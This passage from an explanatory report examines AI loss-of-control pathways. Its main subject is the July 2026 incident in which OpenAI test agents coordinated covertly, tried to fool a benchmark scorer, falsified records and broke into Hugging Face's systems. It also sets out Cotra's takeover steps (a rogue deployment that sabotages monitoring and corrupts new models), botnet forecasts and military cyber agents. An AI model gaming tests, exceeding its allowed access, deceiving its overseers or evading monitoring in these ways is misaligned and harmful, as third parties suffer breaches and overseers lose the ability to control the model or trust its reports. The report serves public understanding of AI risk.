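The takeovers described so far are imaginary, but a real attack took place in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. The agents combined several partial capabilities, but they seem to have been trying to pass a test rather than gain power over people.

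### A test that many agents could not pass

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began during training, when an agent left a note on a shared internal service on 12 May asking other agents for a file it needed. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By late May, agents were also accessing the internet without permission.

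One team noticed agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 27 June led security staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board, but the staff on call saw no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Those leading the response still did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

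The test that followed, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each agent receives software with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to find out the most its models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing time to work for days. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough access to reach the flag. OpenAI's models rarely gave up, even on the impossible tasks.

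### Five days in July

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face for METR and Redwood Research. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

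Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

Dozens or hundreds of agents worked on each of their main projects. One group gathered information about the scorer, another tried to replace impossible tasks with solvable ones, and a third tried to falsify records of their actions. Some experiments risked ruining an agent's chance of passing, so coordinators recruited agents that had little time left or already expected to fail. One of these agents wrote in its reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

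The agents' search for information about the scorer led to the attack. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login details on the public internet. The next day, agents discovered previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and over 90% of the 533 agents then established on the message board joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 mentioned wanting to learn about the scorer or reach it directly, and 21 mentioned wanting to help other agents. An AI model sorted these motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

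Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". None told a person, and only three to six seem to have considered doing so.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

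### How people found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and suspected an AI agent, but according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, it learned only the following week whose agent it was. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

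Meanwhile, agents had returned to OpenAI's network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of its research computers, and a security alert that day led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced this the next day.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions over a weekend but found no evidence that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that a similar attack on a hospital or a bank might have done much more harm.

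Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Under the loosest definitions it was, because OpenAI failed to predict or steer its agents. But its staff could have ended the tests at any time. For most of the incident they did not know they needed to, and they began to do so once they understood what was happening.

Anthropic and Meta also reported similar cases. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). In early August, Meta reported that a model had found ways around another company's security. These cases make it harder to blame the behaviour on one company's training, though people had disabled some safeguards in Anthropic's case too.

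### What the investigators could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigation also excluded the agents' later break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

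The investigators needed those models because they had about 1,300 records of individual agents to read, most of them extremely long. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, even though it was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. At least 96 of the records, about 7%, contained false entries made by the agents, apparently as small trials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that the investigation was a brief review, not a full inquiry into causes.

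The figures for the incident's scale are fairly reliable. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, and concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Their findings about motives and secrecy are weaker because they rely more on the AI model's interpretation.

### Cotra's pathway through an AI company

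Writing for herself, Ajeya Cotra drew a much more alarming conclusion than the joint report did. Platformer reported her saying that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In a typical earlier case, one agent edited the tests it was supposed to pass. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days, and Cotra thinks they were willing to start projects that might have taken weeks. She fears that another jump this large would lead agents to set up a **rogue deployment**, meaning AI systems that run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them.

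Cotra described how this could lead to a takeover in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*:

1. Agents create a rogue deployment inside an AI company, perhaps of 100 to 10,000 agents, hidden among the many that the company uses legitimately.
2. They interfere with monitoring and recruit each new model that the company trains, or corrupt its training data to make it loyal to them.
3. The company hands over more of its research and operations to AI, until the hidden group controls the company and the development of later models.
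4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these models, which gives the group a chance to seize physical power.

Like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, the agents gain more by staying inside the company than by escaping. No step requires a decisive capability. The agents start with hacking and deception, but they get most of their power because people give AI systems more work and trust the results.

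In late August 2026, Cotra wrote that the most advanced agents would probably be capable of the first step, establishing a rogue deployment, within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. In the interview she called this "quite likely" unless security improved dramatically. She did not say that agents would certainly use this capability, and she did not predict a takeover within six months. She thinks the later steps are plausible but gives no date for them.

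Her "more than 50%" is her impression of how far AI behaviour has moved in several respects, such as how many agents cooperate and how long their plans are. It is not a probability either. Nobody knows how much further AI behaviour would have to move before a takeover became possible. The last two steps also depend on human choices. For example, a company could keep people in charge of training new models, and a government could avoid relying on a single supplier.

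Cotra's argument is most persuasive at its second step. People might not notice AI systems sabotaging their monitoring, because AI systems already make strange mistakes, as GPT-5.6 Sol did during her own investigation. Staff who found one more error in thousands of pages of AI-written analysis would probably blame ordinary sloppiness. More time would give people more chances to catch the group, but would also let it recruit more new models.

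### Lax security and rewarded behaviour

Several experts think talk of rogue AI distracts from OpenAI's mistakes. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He called the security around the test extremely lax and said the agents communicated because OpenAI had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, blamed negligence rather than a super-capable AI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She also argues that the story of AI with its own intentions lets the company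 avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

OpenAI's findings support much of this. It was already using AI monitors to read the reasoning of many other agents, but not the agents in this test. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In tests of the same kind, it found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that unauthorised communication and elaborate cheating had become more common during training, and that training had reinforced the cheating.

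But "exactly" goes too far. The agents' instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and nobody had trained them to attack Hugging Face. Cotra accepts that training may have rewarded parts of the behaviour, such as leaving messages or trying to break out, but points out that it couldn't have rewarded the whole plan, which took days and had never come up before. OpenAI trained the agents to behave in ways that led to an attack it didn't intend, which is what worries people who fear that AI systems will learn the wrong goals.

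The security researchers cited in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* described the attack as loud, preventable and based on old techniques. The article appeared about a week after OpenAI's announcement, and later reports showed that the agents had also discovered new flaws. Still, the attack was certainly loud, so it is poor evidence that agents could stay hidden from a company looking for them.

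Negligence and dangerous AI can both be part of the explanation. A careless company can lose track of an AI system that a careful one would have caught, and companies in a race have reasons to be careless. The objection is stronger against Cotra's timetable. Since July, OpenAI has begun to require monitoring, with automatic alerts to staff, whenever models this capable can use tools in training or testing. A rogue deployment would now have to get past people who know about the July attack.

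### Which abilities the agents showed

| Ability | What the agents did | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI's AI monitors were not watching |
| Cooperation | Divided up work, shared discoveries and usually obeyed coordinators | They sometimes overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to wait |
| Persistence | Worked for days and passed projects on to later agents | Each agent had a fixed budget |
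| Deception | Falsified some records | They aimed at the scorer and rarely at people |
| Long-term aims | Planned several days ahead | They showed no clear aim beyond the test |
| Survival outside the company | Got programs running on other companies' computers | They depended on OpenAI to run the models behind them |

The agents' cooperation is the most important new evidence, because Karnofsky had only assumed that AI systems would work together. In July, hundreds of agents did so without human instruction, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the rest. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, said the incident had disproved his belief that a conspiracy among AI systems would collapse as soon as one of them told someone.

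However, nearly all of these agents were copies of one model with similar tasks, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in other settings. The incident therefore supports Amodei's concern that related systems will fail together, but it is little evidence about whether AI systems from rival companies would cooperate. The agents also wrote their plans in reasoning that people could read, and the plans stayed secret because OpenAI was not reading it.

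The agents could continue a project after any one of them stopped running. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to another that had more computing time left. As Cotra reads OpenAI's report, agents running on a different model later found the old messages and finished the project of replacing impossible tasks. Passing on work this way would also help a rogue deployment, because a group could pursue a plan for longer than any of its members could.

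The AI models behind the agents stayed at OpenAI. Patel noted that the agents had left programs at Hugging Face that restarted themselves, so Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild part of its system, but those programs were tools that the models directed. In the period that Cotra studied, the agents also seem to have lacked the access to launch more agents. In the ABC News article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described how an AI system might rent or steal computing power elsewhere so that its developer could no longer switch it off. The July agents did not do this, although Amodei cites their attack in his forecast about a takeover of the internet.

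Some agents also gathered passwords and internet access in case these came in useful, but they hardly ever tried to deceive human overseers. Cotra suspects this was only because the paper they had read about the test described an automated check, which they then set out to fool. She thinks they might have put as much effort into deceiving people if the paper had described people reading their records. Nobody can rerun the test to find out, because OpenAI has cut off access to the research model, even for its own researchers.

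## The forecast that AI agents could take over the internet

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published a forecast based on an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had announced less than two months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the attack had hurt nobody and done very little economic damage, but he thought that agents with the same bad behaviour and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and he expected it to keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

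For comparison, two computer worms that spread around the world in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, together did more than $14 billion of damage, according to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025). Amodei was imagining something more than ten times as costly. Even that would cost less than the least expensive infrastructure disaster that Stix and colleagues found in the literature, which came to $2.26 trillion.

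The period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027, so as of December 2026 it has not begun. In mid-November, IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) still presented the forecast as a warning. The forecast may be hard to score even after the period ends, because Amodei predicted an ability rather than an event, and agents might have been able to build a botnet even if none has appeared by October 2027. He gave no probability and did not specify how much of the internet the agents would control, for how long, or where their models would run.

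Amodei made the forecast to support a proposal that AI companies slow down. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same within hours. Altman also agreed that companies should slow down, but this does not imply that he agreed with Amodei's forecast about the botnet.

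### What an AI botnet would need

A botnet is a network of computers and other connected devices that someone has infected and can control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. One infected camera can do little harm, but hundreds of thousands of them can send so much traffic to a website that nobody else can use it. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, gives two examples. Mirai, which appeared about ten years ago, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers.

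Criminals can run a botnet cheaply because the program on each device is tiny and the device's owner pays for the electricity. In an AI-run botnet, agents rather than people would choose targets and infect new devices to replace those that defenders cleaned up. But a home camera can't run a large AI model, so the agents would need powerful computers somewhere.

In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says that an attacker who uses a company's model depends on a service that the company can watch and cut off. He calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An attacker who uses an open model, which anyone can download, still has to pay for computing power.

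The need for computing power may be a fairly loose limit, though. One Nvidia H100 chip could run up to 20 copies of a large open model, according to the figures used earlier to check Karnofsky's argument. The 1,200 agents that communicated in July would therefore need 60 such chips in theory and perhaps a few hundred in practice, which a medium-sized company could rent. A million agents would need at least 50,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide. Computing power therefore limits the number of agents more than the size of the botnet, since each agent could direct thousands of simple devices.

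### How good AI is at hacking

The most systematic evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measures how long a hacking task would take a human expert and checks whether a model can do it alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months before making that estimate, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months.

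Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well. The set had no harder tasks, so AISI could no longer tell where the models' limits were.

AISI also runs longer tests in simulated networks, where a model has to link many steps into one attack.

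| Test | Task | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps through a corporate network, about 20 hours' work for an expert | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | 7 steps against an industrial control system | 3 of 10 attempts | Did not complete it |

No model had completed Cooling Tower before. However, both networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the models began with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI says its results do not show how well models would do against defended systems, and it is building tests with active defences.

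If the length of the tasks models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, they would manage tasks 2.4 times as long after six months and almost six times as long after a year. That is a large improvement within the period of Amodei's forecast, and developers have already released stronger models than the ones in the table. But nobody knows how long a task taking over the internet would be, so the trend can't confirm his date.

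Attacks outside the laboratory provide rougher evidence, and people chose the goal in both of the following cases. Veiga reports that hackers used Anthropic's AI in a 2025 attack on about 30 companies and government agencies, and that Anthropic thinks the hackers very likely worked for the Chinese state. Sabin describes a worm that researchers at the company Calif built with help from AI. It could hijack accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

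Agents went beyond their instructions in AISI's own tests, which gave them internet access and switched off some safety filters. On 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, including an attempt by Claude Mythos 5 to manipulate a real programmer. The misbehaviour that Amodei assumes would continue therefore occurred in about one run in twelve, in tests by an organisation that specialises in this danger.

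### Whether anyone could take over the whole internet

Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. The internet consists of many separate networks built with different technology, and a flaw in one kind of router doesn't help an attacker break into another kind. Even the four botnets of March 2026 had infected only a tiny fraction of the billions of devices online. Dhamani thinks it is more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

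| Possible meaning | Closest thing that has happened | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly controlling millions of simple devices | Criminals have done it | Little, until the devices attack something |
| Being able to stop many important services at once | A faulty software update did this by accident in 2024 | Those services, until someone repaired them |
| Running most of the world's servers and locking out their owners | Nothing similar | Control of most of the computers the economy depends on |
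| Keeping AI models running where nobody can find them or turn them off | Agents left programs on Hugging Face's servers, but their models stayed at OpenAI | Control of those models |

Dhamani's objection is very strong against the third meaning, which is the natural reading of "the entire internet", but weaker against the second. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson, the head of security at the software company Ivanti, said that thousands of agents could cause serious disruption by making "good enough" decisions very fast.

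An accident in 2024 partly supports the forecast. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, banks and government offices. The outage is good evidence that an attacker could break a great many machines through a single supplier. It is much weaker evidence that the attacker could keep control of them, because a crashed computer is useless to a botnet. Keeping control would require a tampered update that went unnoticed for a long time.

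Agents have already tried to attack through suppliers. Franzen cites a Reuters report that researchers had linked OpenAI's agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a library of code that programmers around the world build into their own software. RubyGems had not confirmed who was responsible when 字母榜 wrote about the case in September. Later that month, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

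Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how to get from the concept to reality. That is a fair criticism of Amodei's single sentence. Tests and incidents fill in some of the missing steps, mainly how agents would get into systems, but they provide little evidence about how agents would stay in millions of them while defenders, who also have AI, tried to remove them. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used leading models to search the institute's own cloud systems for mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones.

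Some defenders will be slower than others. The Associated Press points out that a company like Google can strengthen its systems, but schools, hospitals and water plants can take years to install fixes.

### Whether people could still switch the agents off

The last meaning in the table requires the fewest machines and matters most for loss of control. It describes Anthony Aguirre's scenario, in which an AI system runs on rented or stolen computing power that its developer can't switch off. Aguirre told the Associated Press that the system might pay for the chips itself, or that somebody else might pay without knowing it was there. The system could then look for more money or hack more hardware.

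John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks this is "completely unrealistic" with current models. He agrees that a model could become hard to control if it could keep reappearing on new systems as people shut it down. But the most capable models need massive data centres, so few places in the world could host them.

Thickstun is right that the shortage of suitable computers helps defenders, because investigators would have to search thousands of data centres instead of billions of devices. But he assumes the agents would need more hardware than they do in Aguirre's scenario. A few hundred rented chips would be a very small part of a large data centre, and the owner might take the agents for an ordinary paying customer. The agents would find it harder to obtain a copy of their own model, which can fill many hundreds of gigabytes and which AI companies guard closely.

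Open models remove this obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open models hacked about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. Open models are also cheaper to use. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with the best open model, GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

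If the gap stayed the same, open models would match Claude Mythos Preview by about November 2026. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat that model's unusually large jump. With its American counterpart, it later found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, was behind the leading American ones. Even so, one of Lee's two constraints, companies' monitoring of their own customers, will probably be gone within months of each advance. The other, the cost of computing power, would remain, but stolen money could cover it.

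### From networks to power and water

According to the Associated Press, an AI takeover of the internet could mean attacks on power grids, water systems, transport and banks. Money is already digital, so hacking can reach it directly. To interfere with a water plant, though, an attacker has to get from the office computers to the system that controls the valves and pumps, and careful operators keep the two separate. The attacker then has to understand that plant well enough to do more than set off an alarm.

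The Cooling Tower test covers part of this route, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as an attack on an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview's three successes show that a model can sometimes complete such an attack when nobody is resisting. Real plants differ from one another even more than office networks do, so success at one would not necessarily carry over to the next. But agents could work on hundreds of plants at the same time, while a country has a limited number of engineers who can respond.

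Aguirre concedes that an AI system might have no reason to attack a hospital. He finds it easier to imagine people using AI against vital services, for ransom or in a conflict between states.

### Military agents that slip out of control

In a conflict, a government might build the dangerous agent on purpose. Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, describe "military AI cyber agents", which would plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state without human supervision. They argue that safety researchers worry too much about a future superintelligence, and that experts on military ethics worry too much about armed robots, which would soon run out of fuel or ammunition if they escaped control.

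At the time of the forecast, in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had used such an agent. But specialised AI tools could already help with every stage of a cyberattack, and the main thing missing was a reliable planner to connect them. AISI's 2026 results suggest that general-purpose models now provide much of what was missing, at least against undefended networks.

Dubber and Lazar then give two reasons why an accident could become a catastrophe. First, states would aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives a state power over its enemies. A small country without nuclear weapons might even want an agent that retaliates automatically if its government is destroyed. Fear of falling behind would push states to use agents before testing them properly. Second, an agent could copy itself around the world or divide its model among many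 machines. If defenders removed some of the copies or pieces, the rest could rebuild them, and defenders could never be sure they had found the last one.

This pathway is unusual because it doesn't require an AI system to develop a wish for power. The agent would continue a mission that people had given it, even after they could no longer call it off. That would be a loss of control but not necessarily a takeover.

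The weakest part of the argument is the claim that software escapes the supply problems that limit robots. A large AI model also depends on supplies, including chips and electricity. Dubber and Lazar admit that a model divided among distant machines would be slow and hard to coordinate, but they call these engineering problems and expect solutions within a few years, particularly if a state pays for them. They also doubt that such large programs would be easy to spot, because thieves have several times copied hundreds of gigabytes from big organisations before anyone noticed. This is a good answer for a single copy, but a network that constantly moved pieces of itself around would give defenders many more chances to detect it.

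They also doubt that an autonomous agent would be too fragile to survive, since WannaCry and NotPetya did their damage without being able to adapt. But both outbreaks ended fairly quickly, and they caused enormous losses without threatening anyone's control of a country.

The harm a surviving agent could do depends largely on what people can run without the systems it controls. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate parts and keeping manual controls, paper records and ways to restart systems offline. They say that much existing infrastructure lacks these protections because they cost money or because operators trust their outer defences, but they give no figures. A town whose staff can operate the pumps by hand might get through an attack with a few days of disruption. If nobody remembers how to operate them, or if the agent has damaged equipment that takes months to replace,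 the same attack could kill people. An agent that came back after every repair would be worse, although repeated attacks would give operators a strong reason to disconnect the plant from the network permanently.

### Money, computing power and access

Hacking could get an AI system money, chips, secrets, and access to factories and robots, which AI systems in nearly every takeover story need early on. Hacking could also give it what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage if an attack on power and water killed enough people. But people would still own the buildings housing the machines. They could cut cables, replace chips and guard the doors, and an AI system that could only hack would have no way to stop them. Wrecking the grid to hold them off would also threaten its own electricity supply. On the evidence of 2026, cyber ability is therefore a partial capability, though probably the one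 that most pathways would use first.

The best reason to doubt this judgement is the cost of disconnecting things. Dubber and Lazar think that completely removing a well-hidden agent might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. If so, governments might be able to eliminate it but decide that doing so was too expensive, as they already tolerate some cybercrime. This would count as a loss of control under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires only that regaining control be "extremely costly", even if the agents had not defeated anyone. The agents would then have time to acquire the other abilities they lacked.

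## Whether AI systems could keep running without people

An AI system that controlled every computer on the internet would still need people to run power stations, repair servers and make chips. If it killed them, its machines would soon stop. Some writers conclude that every pathway to human extinction requires **self-sufficiency**, the ability of AI systems to keep their power supply, chip production and machines going without human labour.

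Ajeya Cotra set a strict test of AI self-sufficiency in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AI systems would pass if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after everyone suddenly died. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, build power plants and repair the robots that did the work.

### Robots in place of nanotechnology

Self-copying nanomachines would make an AI system self-sufficient, but one argument from online forums is that it could kill everyone without them. The argument assumes that nanotechnology is impossible and that no AI becomes vastly more intelligent than people. In its scenario, an AI system secretly gains control of one country, perhaps as the adviser to its president. Robots then spend about a year building power supplies, hidden data centres and more robots. The AI system attacks only after this, using several pathogens,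 nuclear weapons against bunkers, and drones against the survivors.

Ordinary robots lack the secrecy and speed of nanotechnology. An AI system would have difficulty hiding enough of them to replace the human economy, and another government might bomb them first. One reply is that the AI system could build them openly, because companies would want to buy a data centre that robots could maintain.

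The claim that every pathway to extinction requires self-sufficiency is slightly too strong. RAND's researchers list self-sufficiency among their four requirements, but one of their cases looks like an exception. If human workers had released enough of the strongest greenhouse gases, the planet would stay uninhabitable even if no AI system was still running. An AI system whose goals didn't depend on its own survival could use that method. The requirement still holds for any AI system whose goals include outlasting people.

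### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI system could survive without people even if it started with very little. He imagines that everyone has died and that an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann survives on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots it can steer. The robots collect chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and build crude new robots from scrap. Panels last about 30 years, and Byrnes expects well-kept chips to last for decades, so the AI would have decades to rebuild a chip industry. It could use methods that are too slow for human companies, such as drawing circuits with a beam of electrons, which needs much simpler machines.

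A critic replied that modern supply chains are fragile and that the power grid would fail within days. The critic thought that unless AI systems had already automated the economy, they would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to become able to keep producing robots. Byrnes pointed out that his AI doesn't use the grid. The critic then agreed that the AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether such an AI would exist when it was needed. Byrnes assumes that future AI will need only about one chip to match a person. The largest open models of 2026 require hundreds of gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so these models need a server with eight or more chips. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts. Running it day and night would take roughly 150 rooftop solar panels and a large battery, which is a lot for two robots to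 connect and maintain.

Robots may be a bigger obstacle than chips to AI systems running without people. Other participants in these discussions expected each robot made from scrap to be clumsier than the one that built it, while the original robots wore out. If there were only two robots, a bad fall by one could end the AI's attempt to keep itself running. A thousand robots in an abandoned factory would give it a much better chance, and that scenario becomes more plausible every year as companies buy more robots.

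### A data centre's year

This table gives rough estimates of when a large data centre's operation would be affected if it lost all its staff and suppliers on 1 January.

| Need | What machines could do in 2026 | What still took people | When the loss would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Balance supply and demand | Fuelling and repairing power stations and lines | Hours to days |
| Cooling | Adjust pumps and fans | Cleaning filters, fixing leaks, replacing pumps | Days to weeks |
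| Repairs and spare parts | Find the fault; swap some cables and parts in trials | Most physical repairs | Months |
| Transport | Drive on some roads | Loading, repairs, most lorries and ships | Days for fuel, months for parts |
| New chips | Carry out most routine steps in a chip factory | Adjusting and repairing the factory's machines | Years |
| Mining | Drive trucks and drills at some mines | Repairs and irregular tasks | Years |

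The best evidence is about repairs. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in clusters of 100,000 AI chips, something fails every 15 to 18 minutes, or about 30,000 times a year. The paper describes a system at Google that works out which of a machine's 100 or more replaceable parts is broken. The system catches over 95% of faulty parts, and when it identifies a part as faulty, it is right more than 95% of the time. It reduced the time that machines with graphics chips were out of service by 18%. But it only chooses the repair, which a human technician carries out, and experts take over the hardest cases.

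Robots are starting to do some of the technicians' work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarises interviews by WIRED, reports that Meta has been testing two-armed robots on network cables in Iowa since June 2025. Other machines switch servers off and on, or remove and reinsert parts. The cable robots work under supervision and are slower than people. Meta's inventory robots have trouble with corners and can't tell a green light from a red one. One worker thought a successful cable robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some jobs. But Meta has admitted internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems.

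Robots elsewhere do narrower jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that robot dogs patrol data centres for intruders. A drilling robot made more than 90,000 holes for one company's new data centres, according to its makers' figures in Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations*.

Without repairs, the computers would fail gradually. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper about recovering from hardware faults, cites failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM. At those rates, between 54% and 78% of the machines would still work after a year, and 5% to 30% after five years. The real decline might be slower, because restarting a machine fixes some faults and robots could take parts from broken ones. A power cut would shut the data centre down, but broken computers probably wouldn't do so in the first year.

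Engineers who plan data centres in orbit have to design them to run without people on site, since technicians can't visit. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that each megawatt of computing would need about 70 repairs a year. The design still relies on spare parts delivered from Earth every six months. It also needs robots that can rescue other robots, and engineers haven't developed these rescue robots yet.

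### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AI systems might be self-sufficient within five years and probably will be within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years, thinks there is less than a 10% chance that this will happen within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

In their debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagreed about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main limit is their software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies also limit them. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, and a human body can work for decades. He recalled watching small delivery robots that seemed ready to be everywhere. Six years later, the company behind them was much larger, but the robots were still not everywhere, even though they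 had needed no major hardware breakthrough.

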